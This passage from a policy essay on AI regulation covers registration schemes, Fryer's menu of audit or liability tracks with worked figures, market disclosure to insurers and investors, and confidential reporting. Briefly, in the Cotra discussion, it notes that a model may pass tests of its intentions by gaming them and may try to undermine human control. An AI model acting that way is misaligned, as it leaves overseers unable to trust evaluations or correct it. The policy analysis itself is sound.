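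Registration gives the government facts that no customer has enough reason to pay for, and uses ordinary contracts to make developers comply. But customers learn only that a registration is valid, so a deployer that wanted the test results would still have to negotiate for them. The scheme also puts little pressure on developers to register models that nobody buys. For example, no customer would have checked the registration of the research model behind most of the July attack. A law could extend the duty to internal models, but officials would then have to enforce it without help from buyers.

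### Letting developers choose their own rules

In March 2026 the Harvard economist Roland Fryer suggested a way to draw out information that a regulator cannot observe. *The Economics of Regulating AI* starts from the problem that companies know their own costs, motives and conduct much better than the government does, and behave strategically because of it. Fryer believes broad, uniform rules can backfire. He says companies he works with have abandoned hiring software that chose more on merit than people did, because using it exposed them to lawsuits.

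Fryer would instead offer companies a menu of rules. A company could open its records to a certified auditor and face lighter regulation, or keep them closed but have to pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. The menu is designed so that companies with little to hide choose the first option and companies that fear an audit choose the second.

Suppose a safe developer's models cause 5 units of expected harm a year and a risky developer's models cause 20. An audit on the open track costs 3. If a risky developer enters this track, the auditor has a three-in-four chance of exposing it, and the penalty is 40, so the developer expects to pay 30 on top of the audit.

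| Developer | Open track | Closed track | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3 | 5 | Open |
| Risky | 3 + 30 = 33 | 20 | Closed |

Each developer picks the track meant for it, and the regulator learns which is which without having to find out in advance. In general, let *a* be the cost of the audit, *q* the chance that the auditor exposes a risky developer, *F* the penalty, and *S* and *R* the expected harm from the safe and the risky developer. The menu works if

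*a* < *S* and *a* + *qF* > *R*.

The second condition fails if the auditor is too unlikely to expose the risky developer. With only a one-in-four chance of exposure, that developer would expect to pay 13 on the open track and would choose it over paying 20 on the closed one. To keep the risky developer off the open track, the regulator would have to raise the penalty above 68. But a higher penalty also makes the auditor's mistakes more costly. At a penalty of 68, even a 3% chance of being wrongly condemned would make the open track slightly more expensive than the closed one for the safe developer.

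The menu can also fail to distinguish very safe developers from risky ones. A developer whose models cause only 1 of expected harm would rather pay for that harm than pay 3 for an audit, so it would keep its records closed, as a risky developer would. A fee of 3 for using the closed track would solve this. The very safe developer would then have to pay 4 on the closed track, so it would choose the open one, while the risky developer would pay 23 and still choose the closed track.

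A developer may not know which type it is, especially if its models are new. If it thinks the two are equally likely, it expects to pay 18 on the open track and 12.5 on the closed track, so it will keep its records closed. Learning its type before choosing would reduce the expected cost to 11.5, so it has a reason to test its models only if testing costs less than 1.

The menu works worst for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose all the expected harm comes from a disaster costing 1,000, with a yearly chance of 0.5% for the safe developer and 2% for the risky one. If each has assets of 100, the closed track costs them only 0.5 and 2 a year in expectation, so both will choose it and keep their records closed.

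Even when the menu works, it reveals more to the regulator than to anyone else. If the government publishes each company's choice, outsiders can tell which developers are probably risky, but not what the danger is or how to protect themselves. People harmed by a safe developer may also go without compensation, because relief from liability is part of the reward for openness. The law could reduce this problem by letting victims sue if the developer was careless.

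### What insurers, buyers and investors would need

The law could deal with limited assets by requiring companies on the closed track to insure themselves for the full 1,000. If insurers knew how dangerous each developer's models were, they would charge the safe developer about 5 and the risky one about 20, plus their own costs, and the menu would work again. But insurers would need that information to set the premiums, and the menu was supposed to reveal it.

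The same difficulty affects other attempts to use markets to make AI safer. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) describe four ways customers and financiers could reward safer developers: insurance, audits, purchasing standards and due diligence by investors. They argue that all four need reliable information in a standard format, and they do not claim that markets alone can protect society.

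They measure the value of an investment by its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty:

risk-adjusted value = *E* − *λσ*,

where *E* is the expected return, *σ* measures how widely the possible returns vary, and *λ* measures how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. With an expected return of 100, a *σ* of 40 and a *λ* of 0.5, the investment is worth 80. If better information about the developer's safety practices cut *σ* to 20, it would be worth 90, so the information would be worth 10 to the investor.

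This gives a developer a reason to disclose facts that reassure investors. But as Tomei and colleagues point out, the expected return leaves out harm to other people unless somebody deliberately includes it. A model that helps criminals attack hospitals would worry an investor only as far as it led to lawsuits, fines or lost sales.

The standard facts they suggest include how much computing power a developer spends on safety work each quarter, and the scale, frequency and results of tests in which people try to make its models misbehave. Such figures are most useful when every developer calculates them in the same way. A single developer gains little by publishing first in a format that nobody else uses, and one with poor figures may prefer that no standard exists. **A legal mandate may therefore be necessary before these markets can work well.**

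Standards sometimes emerge without a law. Tomei and colleagues note that the leading developers report scores on several of the same benchmarks. But those scores mainly show how capable a model is, which helps to sell it. Tomei and colleagues also point to investment funds that promise to consider environmental and social effects, where inconsistent measures have let companies look responsible without changing much. AI companies could do the same with safety if each chose its own measures.

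A government can also set a standard as a buyer. The US military has an annual budget of $916 billion, and its purchasing rules influence how its suppliers design and test their products. If it bought only models with a standard safety report, developers could still refuse to provide one, but few would want to lose so large a customer. Other buyers could then ask for the same report. This would greatly strengthen customers' weak bargaining position, but it would not affect developers that can do without government contracts, and the report might stay confidential.

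Compliance costs matter too. Tomei and colleagues cite research in which tripling a start-up's compliance costs turned an operating profit of 13% into a loss of 7%. They recommend requiring less of small companies. The state laws already do this by reserving their heaviest duties for developers with large revenues.

Another proposal is for the government to ask insurers to price AI risks even where they do not sell cover. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, observes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and recommends doing the same for the most severe AI risks. Every insurer, including some that might otherwise exclude AI and stop asking questions about it, would have to consider the same hypothetical disaster. A wide spread of prices would show how little the insurers knew. But developers would still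 not have to answer the insurers' questions, so the estimates might rest largely on public information and guesswork.

### Confidential reports and public evidence

Some facts are too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to publish. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* summarises a plan under which developers would share more about how they train their models and what their internal models can do, including models they never release. They could give this information to the government, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary. METR acknowledges that sharing it could leak information to competitors or give developers a reason to avoid discovering risks.

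A law could combine this kind of reporting with a duty to warn, which current state laws do not impose on the officials who receive reports. In the router example, the developer would send its test result to an intermediary, which would tell router owners to change the setting without explaining how the model had exploited it. The owners would not need to know that a warning was for sale, or find one another to share its cost. The developer and the intermediary could still negotiate access to further records.

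An intermediary could also pass information between rival developers, who might use it to improve their tests or to screen out dangerous customers. Ball argues that companies risk breaking antitrust law if they share such information directly, and that a government body or private certifier could share it on their behalf.

Confidential reporting leaves the public dependent on the recipient's judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that experts' methods are not yet good enough to make that judgement reliable. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A model may do well on a test of its intentions only because its training taught it to game such tests. Cotra therefore thinks it is premature to talk of verifying and auditing developers' safety claims.

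If Cotra is right, a certificate under Ball's plan or Hadfield's could give false confidence, because certifiers would apply standards that nobody had properly tested. Hadfield agrees that the science is immature, but expects licensed regulators to develop it as they compete. She and Cotra disagree about where that work should happen. Private regulators can study confidential records, but they have a commercial reason to keep their best methods secret. Published evidence lets any researcher find a mistake, though it also helps rivals and sometimes attackers.

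METR has also proposed a way to keep the public better informed about the risk of losing control of frontier AI, meaning that AI systems act against people's wishes and people cannot stop them. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) said on METR's behalf on 30 September that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done. Evaluators can supply some of those facts under voluntary agreements, but METR's experience at Anthropic showed that a developer can withhold much of the best evidence. A law could require developers to publish the evidence behind their main safety claims, with narrow exceptions, and leave evaluators to negotiate for access to the rest.

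### The risk of fixing the terms too early

Any design that includes a standard form or contract could keep a bad form or contract in use. An April 2026 article on Truth on the Market, a law and economics blog, argued that government templates halt experimentation when they are introduced early. Companies that can satisfy the law by using an official form have less reason to try something better, and may worry that a different form will attract a regulator's attention.

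Copying contract terms into a statute could lock in bad ones. Some of METR's early agreements, for example, let developers approve its reports before publication. METR was free to negotiate better terms, but if a legislature had written the early ones into law, developers might still have that power.

The argument for experimenting through contracts is weaker for basic facts than for methods. If developers spent ten years experimenting with different definitions of an incident, insurers and investors could not compare their figures for those years. But evaluators are still learning which records to request and what to ask staff. A legislature could set a common definition of an incident now and require yearly outside access to internal models, while leaving the details of that access to contracts. It could also give the law an expiry date, so that legislators would have to consider what had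 been learned from those contracts before renewing it.
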